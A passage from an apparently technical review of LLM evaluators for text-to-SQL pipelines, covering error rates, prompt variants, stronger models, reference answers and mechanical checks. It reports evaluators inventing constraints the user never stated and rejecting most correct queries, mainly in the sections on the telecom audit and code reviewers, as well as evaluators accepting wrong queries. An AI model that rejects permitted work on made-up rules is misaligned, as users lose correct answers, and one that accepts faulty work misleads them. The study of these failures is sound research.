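Two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, mostly ones that gpt-4o-mini had flagged as unfaithful to the question. They judged 192 right and 42 wrong. An outside annotator, who saw neither their labels nor the evaluators' verdicts, agreed with them on 95.7% of the queries (kappa 0.85). The researchers counted a grade of "minor issue" as acceptance.

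On this contested set, gpt-4o-mini rejected 148 of the 192 right queries (an FRR of 77%) and accepted 6 of the 42 wrong ones (a FAR of 14%). A low FAR means little when an evaluator rejects most queries, whether right or wrong. Only 36 of the 184 queries it rejected were wrong, or 20%, close to the 18% that random rejection would give. Its kappa was 0.04, J was 0.09 and *d′* was about 0.3.

These figures do not describe its everyday performance, because a sample made up mainly of flagged queries is bound to contain many false rejections and few false acceptances. On 200 further queries, which the researchers describe as a random sample, its kappa was 0.42. The difference in kappa comes from which right and wrong queries the researchers selected, not from the proportion of wrong queries, which was about 18% in both samples.

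### The invented constraint

The researchers traced most of the false rejections to one mistake. A column in the customer table grades customers' income with the codes A, B, C, D, E and z. E and z are valid codes for "other" and "not provided". When E, z or an empty value appeared among the first ten rows of a query's result, the evaluator treated only A to D as valid. It rejected the query for including invalid grades, although the user had never asked to leave those customers out.

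The researchers searched the evaluator's written reasons for typical phrases and attributed 98 of the 148 false rejections (66%) to this mistake. Other reasons included the handling of missing values and the lack of a `LIMIT` on the number of rows. The exact share is uncertain because the check on this count was weak. The second coder identified the mistake in only 68% of those 98 cases, and it was gpt-4o-mini, the same model that had written the reasons.

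Evaluators invent requirements on other data too. On BIRD's financial database, their most common mistake of this kind was requiring a query to verify that a particular year or code existed in the data. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) reports something similar for five language models that reviewed Python programs. Of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, 14.1% cited a requirement that the task did not contain, and another 48.2% claimed a fault in the program's logic, often without an example that would demonstrate it.

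### Four changes to the prompt

The researchers then tried four changes to gpt-4o-mini's prompt on the contested set:

- **Step by step:** the evaluator reasons before it gives a verdict.
- **Rubric:** the prompt defines what does and does not make a query unfaithful, and forbids invented objections.
- **No result rows:** the prompt leaves out the preview of the query's result.
- **Stated constraints only:** the evaluator should be conservative and reject a query only if it can name a constraint in the question that the SQL violates.

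| Prompt | FAR | FRR | J | *d′* | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 77% | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Step by step | 71% | 4% | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| Rubric | 58% | 11% | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| No result rows | 60% | 7% | 0.33 | 1.2 | 0.37 |
| Stated constraints only | 74% | 7% | 0.19 | 0.8 | 0.23 |

Every change made the evaluator, which had rejected most correct queries, accept most incorrect ones. The last variant, which the researchers called "strict", had the highest FAR. It was strict about the evidence needed to reject a query, so it rejected fewer.

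The evaluator became better at telling correct queries from wrong ones, but it was still poor at it. With the best prompt, it made about 39 mistakes on the 234 queries, down from 154 originally but only slightly fewer than the 42 it would have made by accepting every query.

Accepted queries were also no more likely to be right under the new prompt. Under the original prompt, 44 of the 50 accepted queries were right, or 88%. Without the result rows, the evaluator accepted about 204 queries, and about 88% of those were right. Users would have received about four times as many answers with the same reliability. The improvement was in the rejections, more than half of which were now correct.

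Part of the swing comes from how the researchers chose the test cases, mainly from queries the evaluator had rejected under the original prompt. Any change that altered its verdicts would therefore reduce rejections in this set, whether the queries were right or wrong. The original prompt's J and *d′* are probably too low for the same reason, so the gain from 0.09 to 0.33 may overstate how much the new prompt helped.

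It is also unclear how much the result rows themselves caused the invented constraint. Leaving them out reversed 93 of the 98 rejections that the researchers attributed to that constraint, but the "stated constraints only" prompt also reversed 93 while keeping the rows. General leniency could explain much of either result.

### The same trade in other experiments

In *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found almost the same pattern in a test that did not select queries by the evaluator's verdict. The evaluator judged whether a query followed the supplied company definition of a business figure, which might specify whether a refund counts in the month of the sale or the month of the refund. The researchers ran each query on 374 small sets of invented accounts and found that 104 queries were wrong and 33 gave the right figure every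 time.

With a basic prompt, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b rejected nearly every query. A second prompt included a checklist and an instruction to reject a query only if the model could describe a concrete case in which the query would fail. A third added the query's result on the current data and the correct figure for the same data. The last row of the table shows the results when a program compares those two figures without a language model.

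| Check | FAR | FRR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 1% | 88% | 0.11 |
| Checklist | 54% | 12% | 0.34 |
| Checklist and both figures | 35% | 3% | 0.62 |
| Comparison of the figures alone | 41% | 0% | 0.59 |

The checklist changed the evaluator's threshold for accepting a query, and J rose to about the same level as in the telecom audit. The larger gain came from the two figures, and simply comparing them achieves most of it. That comparison requires the correct answer on the current data, which an evaluator in an ordinary pipeline does not have. The sample was small, and the researchers wrote the business definitions themselves.

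The same checklist had much less effect on Google's gemma-4-12b, which rejected 32 of the 33 correct queries with the basic prompt and still rejected 25 with the checklist. A prompt that corrects how strictly one model judges queries may therefore do little for another model.

Even the direction of the shift is hard to predict. Step-by-step reasoning made gpt-4o-mini more lenient in the telecom audit, but Jin and Chen found that asking for explanations made GPT-4o stricter. On HumanEval, a standard set of small programming tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs when it answered only yes or no, 59% when it also had to explain its verdict, and 73% when it also had to repair any program it rejected. Its FAR could fall only from 2.4% to 0, so the additional rejections of correct programs lowered J from 0.71 to 0.27.

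Newer models are also sensitive to the prompt. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, mark answers to 600 very hard exam questions. Each model also received the correct answer, which made the task far easier than judging a query. Average accuracy was 96.5% and hardly varied with the prompt, but false acceptances made up 81.3% of the mistakes under a minimal prompt and 52.4% under a long one with detailed instructions and examples. These are shares of all mistakes, so they do not convert to a FAR. Switching models changed the share of false acceptances even more, while giving them less time to reason made no clear difference.

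### Stronger evaluators

Switching to a better model improved the telecom pipeline more than any of the prompts did. The researchers tested the original prompt on three other models: gpt-5.4-mini, the open model Qwen3.6-27B and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The error rates and J in the table are for the contested set. The FARs for Qwen and Opus are calculated from their other published scores.

| Evaluator | FAR | FRR | J | Kappa, contested set | Kappa, 200 further queries |
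|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 14% | 77% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 36% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | about 30% | 4% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 36% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The three stronger models rejected few correct queries and caught far more wrong ones than gpt-4o-mini did under any of the revised prompts. They still accepted about a third of the wrong queries in the contested set. Because that set has only 42 wrong queries, a FAR of 36% is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 51%. The differences between the three models are too small to rank them.

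Prompts mattered less for these models. Across the variants tested, kappa stayed between 0.67 and 0.79 for Qwen and between 0.64 and 0.79 for Opus. Removing the result rows helped gpt-4o-mini most but gave Qwen and Opus their lowest scores, although the differences are within the margin of error. A stronger model may use the rows as evidence where a weaker one treats them as a reason to reject the query.

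Qwen was also stricter than Opus in a larger sample, where it tended to reject queries that Opus graded as having only a minor issue. The researchers labelled 96 queries on which the two disagreed, and agreed with Qwen on 57 and Opus on 39, a difference that could be due to chance. They chose Qwen for routine work because it costs about 1/300 as much per query.

The kappas above 0.9 need some caution. Qwen rejected 40 of the 200 further queries, or 20%, but only about 10% of the pool they came from. A random sample would rarely differ that much, so this one probably contains extra queries that Qwen had rejected. All four of Qwen's mistakes were false rejections, and none of the 160 queries it accepted was wrong. With only 160 acceptances checked, however, up to about 2% of its acceptances could still be wrong. Because wrong queries are uncommon in the pool, that would mean a FAR of up to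 about 15%.

An evaluator's strictness also changes with the data. gpt-4o-mini went from being the strictest evaluator to the most lenient on the 106 questions for BIRD's financial database. It wrongly flagged only 5.7% of the items and accepted 52% of the 27 reference queries that the researchers found to be faulty. The true share of faulty queries it accepted could be higher, because the researchers looked for faults only in items that at least one evaluator had flagged. gpt-5.4-mini had rejected 5% of correct queries in the contested telecom set, but it wrongly flagged 17% of the BIRD items.

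## What an evaluator cannot know without a reference answer

A better prompt or a stronger model cannot supply facts missing from the evaluator's input. Alrashed and colleagues stress that an evaluator in real use has the question, the query and the schema but no reference query, so it cannot use execution accuracy. The reference is missing because a system that already had the right query would run it.

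### Why a proof is out of reach

*Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines two queries as semantically equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database with a given schema. In the Jesenik example, adding a check that each client has an account would not change the correct query's result, because every client of this bank has one. But the two versions could return different counts on a database where some clients had no account, so they are not equivalent by this strict standard.

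No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of SQL queries. A program can run both queries on larger and larger databases, and if they are not equivalent, it will eventually find a database on which their results differ. If they are equivalent, the search never ends, and no general method can determine when to stop. Automated provers do exist for large parts of SQL. Cosette, for example, looks for either a formal proof that two queries are equivalent or a database on which their results differ.

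Provers do not solve the evaluator's problem, because they compare two queries, while the evaluator has to compare one query with a question in ordinary language. To use a prover, someone would first have to translate the question into SQL, which would repeat the generator's task. Provers also ignore what table and column names mean, although those names are often the best clue to what the data represents.

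Zeng and colleagues point out that a single question can also have several valid readings, each with its own correct query. For business use, they suggest a weaker standard that counts two queries as equivalent if they will most likely return the same results on the database in practice. This is closer to what users need, but to apply it an evaluator has to know what data the company is likely to hold.

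### Checking a query means answering the question

Checking a database query can take most of the knowledge needed to write it. A completed sudoku is much easier to check than to solve because the rules are short and every number is visible, but to see that the Jesenik query should not match client numbers with account numbers, an evaluator has to know how clients, accounts and districts are connected.

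*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can judge answers to questions they cannot answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, after finding that 15 of its 40 reference answers were wrong or badly reasoned. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the answers. Five of the models then judged whether each answer was correct, with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human reference.

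The table shows each model's agreement with the experts, as Cohen's kappa. These values can't be converted into false acceptance rates.

| Evaluator | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | no | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| | no | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | yes | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
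| | no | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| | no | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | yes | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| | no | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions they could not answer, all five models judged answers little better than chance without a reference. Part of GPT-4o's drop in kappa from 0.46 to 0.16 may come from the mix of right and wrong answers, since kappa depends on that mix and most of the other models probably also fail the questions GPT-4o cannot answer. But the mix is the same with and without a reference, so it cannot explain the rise from 0.16 to 0.81 when GPT-4o received the human answer. With a human reference, even the small Qwen model agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did without one.

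The reference has to be correct, but a human need not have written it. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer and 0.69 with the human one. With deliberately incorrect references, kappa fell to 0.21, mainly because the judges rejected correct answers. Occasionally a judge detected the mistake and overruled the reference. This corrected the verdict in those cases, but *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) holds that a judge should mark answers by the reference it receives, and a judge that overrules a faulty reference may also overrule a sound one.

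### Models that know the answer and still accept a wrong one

Being able to answer a question does not guarantee that a model will judge other answers to it well. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models judge answers that three mostly weaker models had given on 21 tasks. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% as a judge on questions it could answer and 33% on the others. This gap appears to agree with the results of Krumdick and colleagues, but it may partly reflect how F1 is calculated. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted, and it tends to be low where few answers are right, which is likely on questions that a strong model gets wrong.

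To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation. Let *G* be 1 if the judge can answer the question, *V* be 1 if its verdict is correct, and *A* be 1 if the answer under judgement is right. With *r* for the ordinary correlation between two of these,

```text
r(G,V given A) = [ r(G,V) − r(G,A) × r(V,A) ] / √[ (1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(V,A)²) ]
```

A value of 0 means that, among answers that are equally right or wrong, judges that can answer the question do no better than judges that cannot. The value was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 reported combinations of model and dataset, and it never reached 0.5.

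The two studies are consistent if models often fail to use knowledge they have. All 11 judges marked answers correct more often than the answers were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 rejected only about 60% of wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves.

Other studies have found the same generosity. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated responses to 5,000 prompts without a reference, and their scores clustered near the top of the scale. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) bases its conclusion on tests of judges in three languages.

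Lin and colleagues' remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and then use its own answer as the reference. This raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average, so the judges made more use of what they knew. But on MMLU Pro, the method improved judging only for models that answered more than half the questions correctly, since a judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct one. In text-to-SQL, the evaluator would have to write its own query, so its verdicts would depend on how well it writes queries.

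None of these studies used SQL. An evaluator of queries can see exactly what a query computes, which gives it some advantages over a judge of prose, but it also needs facts that general knowledge does not include.

### Facts that the schema leaves out

A schema may show that the column `gender` holds text without showing whether the text is `F` or `Female`. A few sample values settle that, but they help less with a column that has thousands of different names, because the name in the question may not be in the sample.

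Unit errors can be harder to spot. The telecom table in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* records data usage in bytes, so a query has to divide by a billion to get gigabytes. If a user asks for customers who used more than 5 GB and the query filters for `data_usage > 5`, the database returns everyone who used more than five bytes. The filter looks right to an evaluator that does not know the unit.

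Codes are harder to check, because nothing in the question or the column name explains them. Alrashed and colleagues describe a sales table where `status = 2` means a completed sale. An evaluator can check that the query filters on status, but not that 2 is the right value. In the Jesenik example, BIRD's hint explains that `A2` holds region names, but a company's own database may have no such hint.

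Sometimes the stored data itself is unclear. In the telecom table, a missing value can mean "not interested" or "unknown". Suppose 120 of 1,000 customers are marked as interested in sport, 30 are marked as not interested, and 850 have no value. If a missing value means "not interested", 12% of customers are interested. If it means "unknown", 80% of the customers with a known answer are interested. Neither figure looks absurd, and the right query depends on how the company collected the data.

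Companies also have conventions that no schema records, such as which of several similar columns is the official one. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (Arif and Singh, 2026) describes an evaluator that relies on a hand-written list of such conventions. The list might define "spend" as the column `TotalSpendUSD`, and allow a query to leave out deleted records even if the user did not ask for that. The evaluator never sees the schema and is prompted to assume that every table and column in the query exists. If the list has no entry for "spend", the evaluator can only guess from a column's name whether it is the right one.

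This evaluator gave three production systems average scores between 82 and 91 out of 100. Arif and Singh do not report how often it accepts wrong queries, so the high scores could reflect good systems or a lenient evaluator. The scoring rule allows leniency, because a query that omits one of the question's filters can still score 80, in the band labelled "good", if the model confidently judges the query correct overall.

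### Questions with more than one right answer

An evaluator may also not know what the user meant. Alrashed and colleagues found a benchmark question about which state is the most popular "in terms of commodities distribution". "Most popular" could mean the state with the most records, which calls for `COUNT`, or the one with the largest volume of goods, which calls for `SUM`. The two queries can return different states. An evaluator can check that a query fits a reasonable reading of the question, but not that it fits the one the user meant.

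Such questions are common even in benchmarks, where each question is meant to have a single answer. In the telecom audit's test on BIRD's financial database, at least one of four evaluators objected to 65 of the 106 reference queries. Of those 65, 27 were faulty, 22 were sound, and 16 had ambiguous questions for which more than one query was defensible. Those 16 are 15% of all the questions, and there may be more among those that no evaluator flagged.

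Language models are poor at noticing what they need to ask. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on vague versions of 514 BIRD questions, letting them question a simulated user before writing SQL. Each question needed two clarifications, and the second depended on the first. In one example, the user's wording could refer to a sum of money or to length of tenure, and the question of whether to exclude refunds arises only if it refers to money.

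The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the correct query for 35.9% of these questions. Models that asked more often were no better at finding the clarifications they needed. These models generated queries and could ask the user questions, but an evaluator that only accepts or rejects queries cannot find out what the user meant.

### Reading the question through the query

Most evaluators see the question and the query together, so the query may influence how they interpret the question. For example, "most popular" seems to mean the most records if the query uses `COUNT`, but the greatest volume if it uses `SUM`. The evaluator then checks the query against an interpretation it took from that query.

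The best evidence for this effect comes from outside text-to-SQL. Lin and colleagues attribute the weak link between answering questions and judging answers mainly to the judges' sensitivity to the answer they are judging. The link became much stronger when the judges could compare that answer with their own, as one would expect if it had been influencing their judgment.

Alrashed and colleagues designed one of their checks around the same concern. One model translates the SQL back into a question, and another compares that question with the user's. The first model never sees the user's question, because it might otherwise describe what the query ought to do instead of what it does. This precaution is sensible, but they did not measure how much it helps.

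They also examined ten wrong queries that had passed both this check and a second one that runs the query on invented data. The main faults were missing columns that the user had asked for and overly loose filters, such as an `OR` in place of an `AND`. An evaluator can often find such mistakes by comparing the query with the question, without any special knowledge of the company. The evaluators may have missed them because the query influenced how they read the question, or because they did not check every detail. Ten cases are too few to tell, but they suggest that missing facts are not the only cause of false acceptances.

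In Arif and Singh's design, the generator can influence the evaluator even more directly, because the evaluator receives the user's question together with an expanded version written by the generating system. If the expanded version misreads the user and the SQL follows it, the two will agree, and the original question will be the only evidence of the mistake.

### What extra context changes

In the telecom audit, removing the schema from the prompt lowered gpt-5.4-mini's kappa by 0.20 from 0.63, while removing the preview of the query's result lowered it by only about 0.05. The test used a single table, so the evaluator had no joins to check. The schema probably matters more in a database with many tables.

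The researchers also compared brief schema notes with richer ones on two benchmarks. BIRD's financial database has opaque column names such as `A3`, while the four Spider databases have names in plain English. The table shows the share of items that each evaluator wrongly rejected. For Spider, this share is the FRR because every query in the test was right.

| Evaluator | BIRD, brief notes | BIRD, rich notes | Spider, brief notes | Spider, rich notes |
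|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 5.7% | 3.8% | 11.0% | 15.9% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 17.0% | 11.3% | 9.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 7.5% | 8.5% | not tested on all four | not tested on all four |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

The researchers recommend richer notes only where column names are opaque. Their results support this for gpt-4o-mini, which became stricter on Spider with the richer notes, but not for gpt-5.4-mini and Opus, which wrongly rejected fewer queries there. Qwen's false rejections rose from none to 4 of 44 on the one Spider database where the researchers could run it. The researchers considered all four objections defensible, including one about a column that holds text in one table and whole numbers in another.

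These tests provide little evidence about how richer notes affect false acceptance. With brief notes, the four evaluators accepted between 15% and 52% of the 27 faulty BIRD queries. The researchers report a figure with rich notes only for Qwen, which accepted 22% instead of 15%, a difference of two queries. Good notes are not enough to prevent false acceptances, since direct critique had them in Alrashed and colleagues' experiment and still accepted most of the wrong queries.

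With brief notes, gpt-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18 of the BIRD queries. Richer notes reversed seven of these rejections, all of which had been made for lack of proof that a particular value existed in the data. The other 11 depended on how to interpret the question, which no description of the schema can settle.

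## Checks that test whether a query runs, not whether it is right

Mechanical checks don't need the knowledge the evaluator lacks, because they test something simpler. A program can check whether a query parses, refers to tables and columns that exist, runs, returns any rows, and uses words similar to those in the question. Many pipelines run some of these checks before the evaluator or as part of it. The checks take little compute and catch real faults, but a wrong query can pass all of them.

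### The usual checks

The Jesenik query has two wrong versions. The generator's original returns 0, and the one with mended filters returns 23 instead of 26.

| Check | What it can catch | Original (0) | Filters mended (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query parses | broken grammar | passes | passes |
| Tables and columns exist | invented or misspelled names | passes | passes |
| The query runs | errors that the database reports, time-outs | passes | passes |
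| The result is not empty | filters that match nothing | passes | passes |
| The words resemble the question's | queries on another subject | probably passes | probably passes |

A parser finds a missing bracket or a misplaced clause, but checking names also requires the schema. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a system for Oracle databases that checks every column reference before running the query. This catches a column the model invented, but not a wrong choice between two real ones. The Jesenik join passes because both `client_id` and `account_id` exist.

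Running the query repeats these two tests and adds a few more, such as a time limit. The system in *NL2SQL with Iterative Self-Refinement* (2026) treats any query that runs as syntactically correct, then checks its logic separately. According to *Tool-Assisted Agent on SQL Inspection and Refinement in Real-World Scenarios* (2024), running a query typically reveals only syntax and schema errors. Some databases don't report all of these errors. Gong and colleagues point out that SQLite, a widely used database program, accepts a query that compares a column with a subquery returning several values, and uses only the first value without warning.

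The next check uses the query's result. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) marks a query as "clean" if it runs and returns at least one row, and sends the others to repair. Both Jesenik queries are clean by this rule. Gong and colleagues' check for abnormal results flags a column of only missing values and rejects the Jesenik result of 0, but it accepts the 23.

An empty result can also be the right answer, as *SafeQL* (2026) notes, although many benchmarks treat it as an error. In Gong and colleagues' tests on BIRD, almost every query with an abnormal result was wrong. On Spider, the same check flagged about 51 of MAC-SQL's queries, and 21 of those were right, for an FRR of about 3%.

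A stronger test of the result requires knowing the right answer. In its experiments, *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* compares each result with a stored correct one and can tell the model, for example, that the query should have returned three rows but returned none. A working system has no stored correct results, so it must rely on less precise rules about what looks plausible.

Resemblance between the query and the question is weak evidence that the query is right. It can be measured with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts on similar subjects close together, but Alrashed and colleagues warn that such scores often miss negations and flipped operators. "Students with friends" and "students without friends" differ by a few letters but need opposite queries. In the Jesenik example, resemblance could even favour the wrong query, because the question mentions accounts and the wrong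 query uses the `account` table, which the right query does not need.

Gong and colleagues tested a related check. It looks up each value in the query, such as "New York", and flags the query if another column contains that value and has a name closer to the question. Of the CHESS queries it flagged, 39% were wrong, compared with 32% of all CHESS queries that ran.

A less common check does catch the Jesenik join. It compares each join with the links the schema declares between tables, and rejects joins between columns that refer to different things. When Gong and colleagues applied it to BIRD queries from three systems, 93% to 100% of the queries it flagged were wrong. But it found only 1 of DIN-SQL's 835 wrong queries, 13 of MAC-SQL's 601 and 2 of CHESS's 490. A join that follows a declared link but brings in the wrong table passes this check too.

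### An audit of Spider

Sabadosh and Kotsovsky (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Dataset Quality Assessment*, measured the gap between how many of Spider's reference queries run and how many are right. They examined all 11,840 items in the full release, which includes extra training items beyond the usual 10,181. Every query parsed, and all but three (99.97%) ran. One of the three used a table that its database lacks, and the other two had `ORDER BY` and `LIMIT` where SQLite does not allow them.

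GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged every query. They received the question, the schema and two sample values from each column, but not the query's result. Both models judged the query incorrect for 8.0% of test items, 9.1% of development items and 10.0% of training items, 1,132 items in total.

The researchers drew 212 of these at random and compared each with a corrected query they wrote by hand. They confirmed that 130 (61%) were wrong. Another 59 had smaller faults (such as duplicate rows), 16 had ambiguous questions, and 7 were fine. If the sample is representative, about 690 of the 1,132 queries are wrong, or roughly 6% of Spider, whereas the execution check had found only three. The real total is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out wrong queries that only one model rejected or that both accepted.

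Some of the faults were severe. In 17 queries, a join either had no condition or compared a column with itself, so the database paired rows that had nothing to do with each other. One of these queries returned 18,228 players instead of 13. Another reference query was supposed to count the transactions for each account:

```sql
SELECT count(*), account_id FROM Financial_transactions
```

If a query selects an account number and a count of transactions without a `GROUP BY` clause, SQLite returns the total number of transactions next to an arbitrary account number. PostgreSQL rejects the query, so whether the execution check catches the mistake depends on the database program.

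The two models also missed errors that a check for empty or missing results would have caught. Three reference queries searched for names with the wrong capitalization, such as `timmothy` instead of `Timmothy`, and returned nothing or a missing value. None of the three was judged incorrect by both models. Mechanical checks are therefore still useful alongside a strong evaluator.

SPARQL queries show the same gap. *Assessing SPARQL Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Meyer, Frey and colleagues, 2024) had nine models answer five questions about one knowledge graph, ten times each. About 420 of the 450 queries parsed, regardless of what information the models received about the graph. But correctness, scored from 0 to 1 by comparing the returned items with the expected ones, was 0.19 when the models saw only the schema and 0.76 when they received the identifiers they needed.

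Checking for empty results may be more useful in SPARQL than in SQL, because a wrong identifier in SPARQL usually produces an empty result instead of an error message. The check therefore catches some of the errors that name checks catch in SQL. Meyer and colleagues told the models when a query had a syntax error or returned nothing, and let them try again. On five questions about Wikidata, this raised the score of the three best models from 0.70 to 0.97.

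### Errors that get through

Many silent errors are in the filters. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) sorts 288 semantic errors by type: 129 wrong filters, 44 wrong joins, 31 wrong aggregates (such as a sum in place of a count), 30 wrong groupings, 26 wrong set operations, 19 wrong sort orders or limits, and 9 wrong choices of output columns.

Checks on the result catch only some wrong filters. A filter that is too strict may return nothing, which looks suspicious, but one that is too loose returns extra rows along with the right ones, so it never makes the result empty.

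Loose filters and wrong columns were also the main faults in the ten wrongly accepted queries that Alrashed and colleagues reported. One query used lap times in its conditions but left them out of the output. These ten had passed much stricter checks than direct critique, so they may not be typical of what an ordinary evaluator accepts.

Wrong columns were prominent among those ten queries but made up only 3% of the 288 errors. Ten cases are too few to explain the difference, though part of it may come from how the papers label errors. Alrashed and colleagues counted a query with a helpful extra column as wrong, while *Certified Against Which Oracle?* has a separate category for results that carry the same information.

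Liu and colleagues asked six models to name the types of error in each wrong query, choosing from 31 types. The table gives the range across the models for some of these types.

| Type of error | Share of cases in which the model named it |
|---|---|
| Wrong sort direction | 58–83% |
| Missing condition that the question states | 36–71% |
| Wrong join condition, as in the Jesenik query | 24–58% |
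| Wrong column | 19–33% |
| Missing condition that the question only implies | 0–14% |
| Unneeded column | 0–13% |
| `DISTINCT` missing or misused | 0–7% |
| Wrong join type | 0% |

A query with the wrong join type can drop rows without causing an error. For example, a user might ask for all students and their grades, including students who have not taken a course. An `INNER JOIN` returns only students with a course, while a `LEFT JOIN` from the student table keeps everyone. The shorter list looks complete unless the reader knows who should be on it.

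These percentages measure whether a model named the type of error, not whether it accepted the query. When Liu and colleagues asked the same models only whether each query was right, they rejected 67% to 87% of the wrong ones. A model may reject a query but give a vague reason or choose the label for a similar error. The researchers do not report acceptance rates by type of error, so the 0% for join types does not mean that the models accepted every query with a wrong join.

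Newer models notice when `DISTINCT` is missing, but an evaluator can notice a fault and still accept the query. In the Spider audit, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could grade a query "partially correct", and their instructions listed a missing `DISTINCT` as an example. Sabadosh and Kotsovsky checked 30 queries that both models had given this grade, and 25 returned duplicate rows because `DISTINCT` was missing. When Sabadosh and Kotsovsky reduced the grades to accept or reject, they counted "partially correct" as accept.

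A limit on the number of rows can hide an error in a similar way. *TAHOE* (2026) gives the example of a query that uses `LIMIT 1` when the user wanted to see ties. The query runs and returns a correct row, but omits any others tied for first place.

### What repair leaves for the evaluator

Repair steps remove many of the errors that stop a query from running but few of the errors that don't, so a larger share of the errors that reach the evaluator are in queries that run. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025), methods that used feedback from the database repaired 52% to 70% of syntax and schema errors, but most methods repaired only 24% to 27% of semantic errors.

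Suppose a generator writes 100 wrong queries, of which 40 fail to run and 60 run. If repair fixes 60% of the failing queries and 25% of the running ones, 16 failing queries and 45 running ones remain. The share of wrong queries that run rises from 60% to 74%. The pipeline can discard the 16 that still fail, so the only wrong queries left for the evaluator are the 45 that run.

In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 corrected its own queries and removed every execution error except time-outs and one undefined column. It did not correct semantic errors, such as confusing two columns with similar names.

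Some pipelines use separate agents to check whether a query runs and whether it is right. *Chatting with your ERP* (2025) describes an assistant for business databases in which one agent rewrites a query until it runs. That agent cannot judge whether the result is adequate, so a second agent, the critic, does.

Repair can even make an error harder to notice. The original Jesenik query returns 0, which might prompt further checking. A repair step that looks up the stored values, as *SIRIUS-SQL* does when a filter matches nothing, could correct the branch name and the gender. The query would then return 23 but still use the wrong join.

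Rewriting can also introduce new errors. After *EGREFINE* (2026) replaced obscure column names with clearer ones, MAC-SQL's agents rewrote a correct query that counted the types of government in Africa and dropped its `COUNT(DISTINCT ...)`. Among the queries that the new names affected, 7.7% of MAC-SQL's went from right to wrong, compared with 2.1% of DIN-SQL's.

If repair filters out the visible errors, evaluators should catch fewer errors from systems that repair more. Gong and colleagues' results on BIRD partly fit this prediction. The percentages below show how many of the wrong queries that ran were caught by each check, so the FAR of a check used alone is 100% minus its percentage.

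| | DIN-SQL | Basic prompt | CHESS | MAC-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries that failed to run, of 1,534 | 154 | 95 | 7 | 30 |
| Wrong queries that ran | 835 | 589 | 490 | 601 |
| **Caught by:** | | | | |
| Abnormal result | 37% | 16% | 13% | 7% |
| A filter that matches no rows | 47% | 12% | 11% | 8% |
| Unneeded tables in a join | 16% | 14% | 9% | 10% |
| Another table with the same columns | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
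| Value also found in a better-named column | 6% | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| Join that the schema does not support | 0.1% | 2% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Evaluator's yes-or-no answer | 43% | 10% | 16% | 8% |

After MAC-SQL's Refiner had run, few of the remaining errors produced abnormal results, and the evaluator caught only 8% of them. DIN-SQL's self-correction asks the model to debug a query without giving it an error message. Many more of DIN-SQL's errors produced abnormal results, and the evaluator caught 43%. The performance of the checks for unneeded or similar tables varied much less between the systems.

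The basic prompt does not fit this explanation, because it has no repair step and the evaluator still caught only 10% of its errors. It lists frequent values from each column, which may have prevented many wrong filters. On Spider, the check for abnormal results caught 14% of the errors from both the basic prompt and MAC-SQL, so the Refiner made no visible difference there.

DIN-SQL may also be a special case. In a separate check, a language model found that 15% of DIN-SQL's wrong queries on BIRD contradicted the benchmark's hints, compared with 1% to 4% for the other systems. An evaluator that sees the same hints can easily catch such mistakes.

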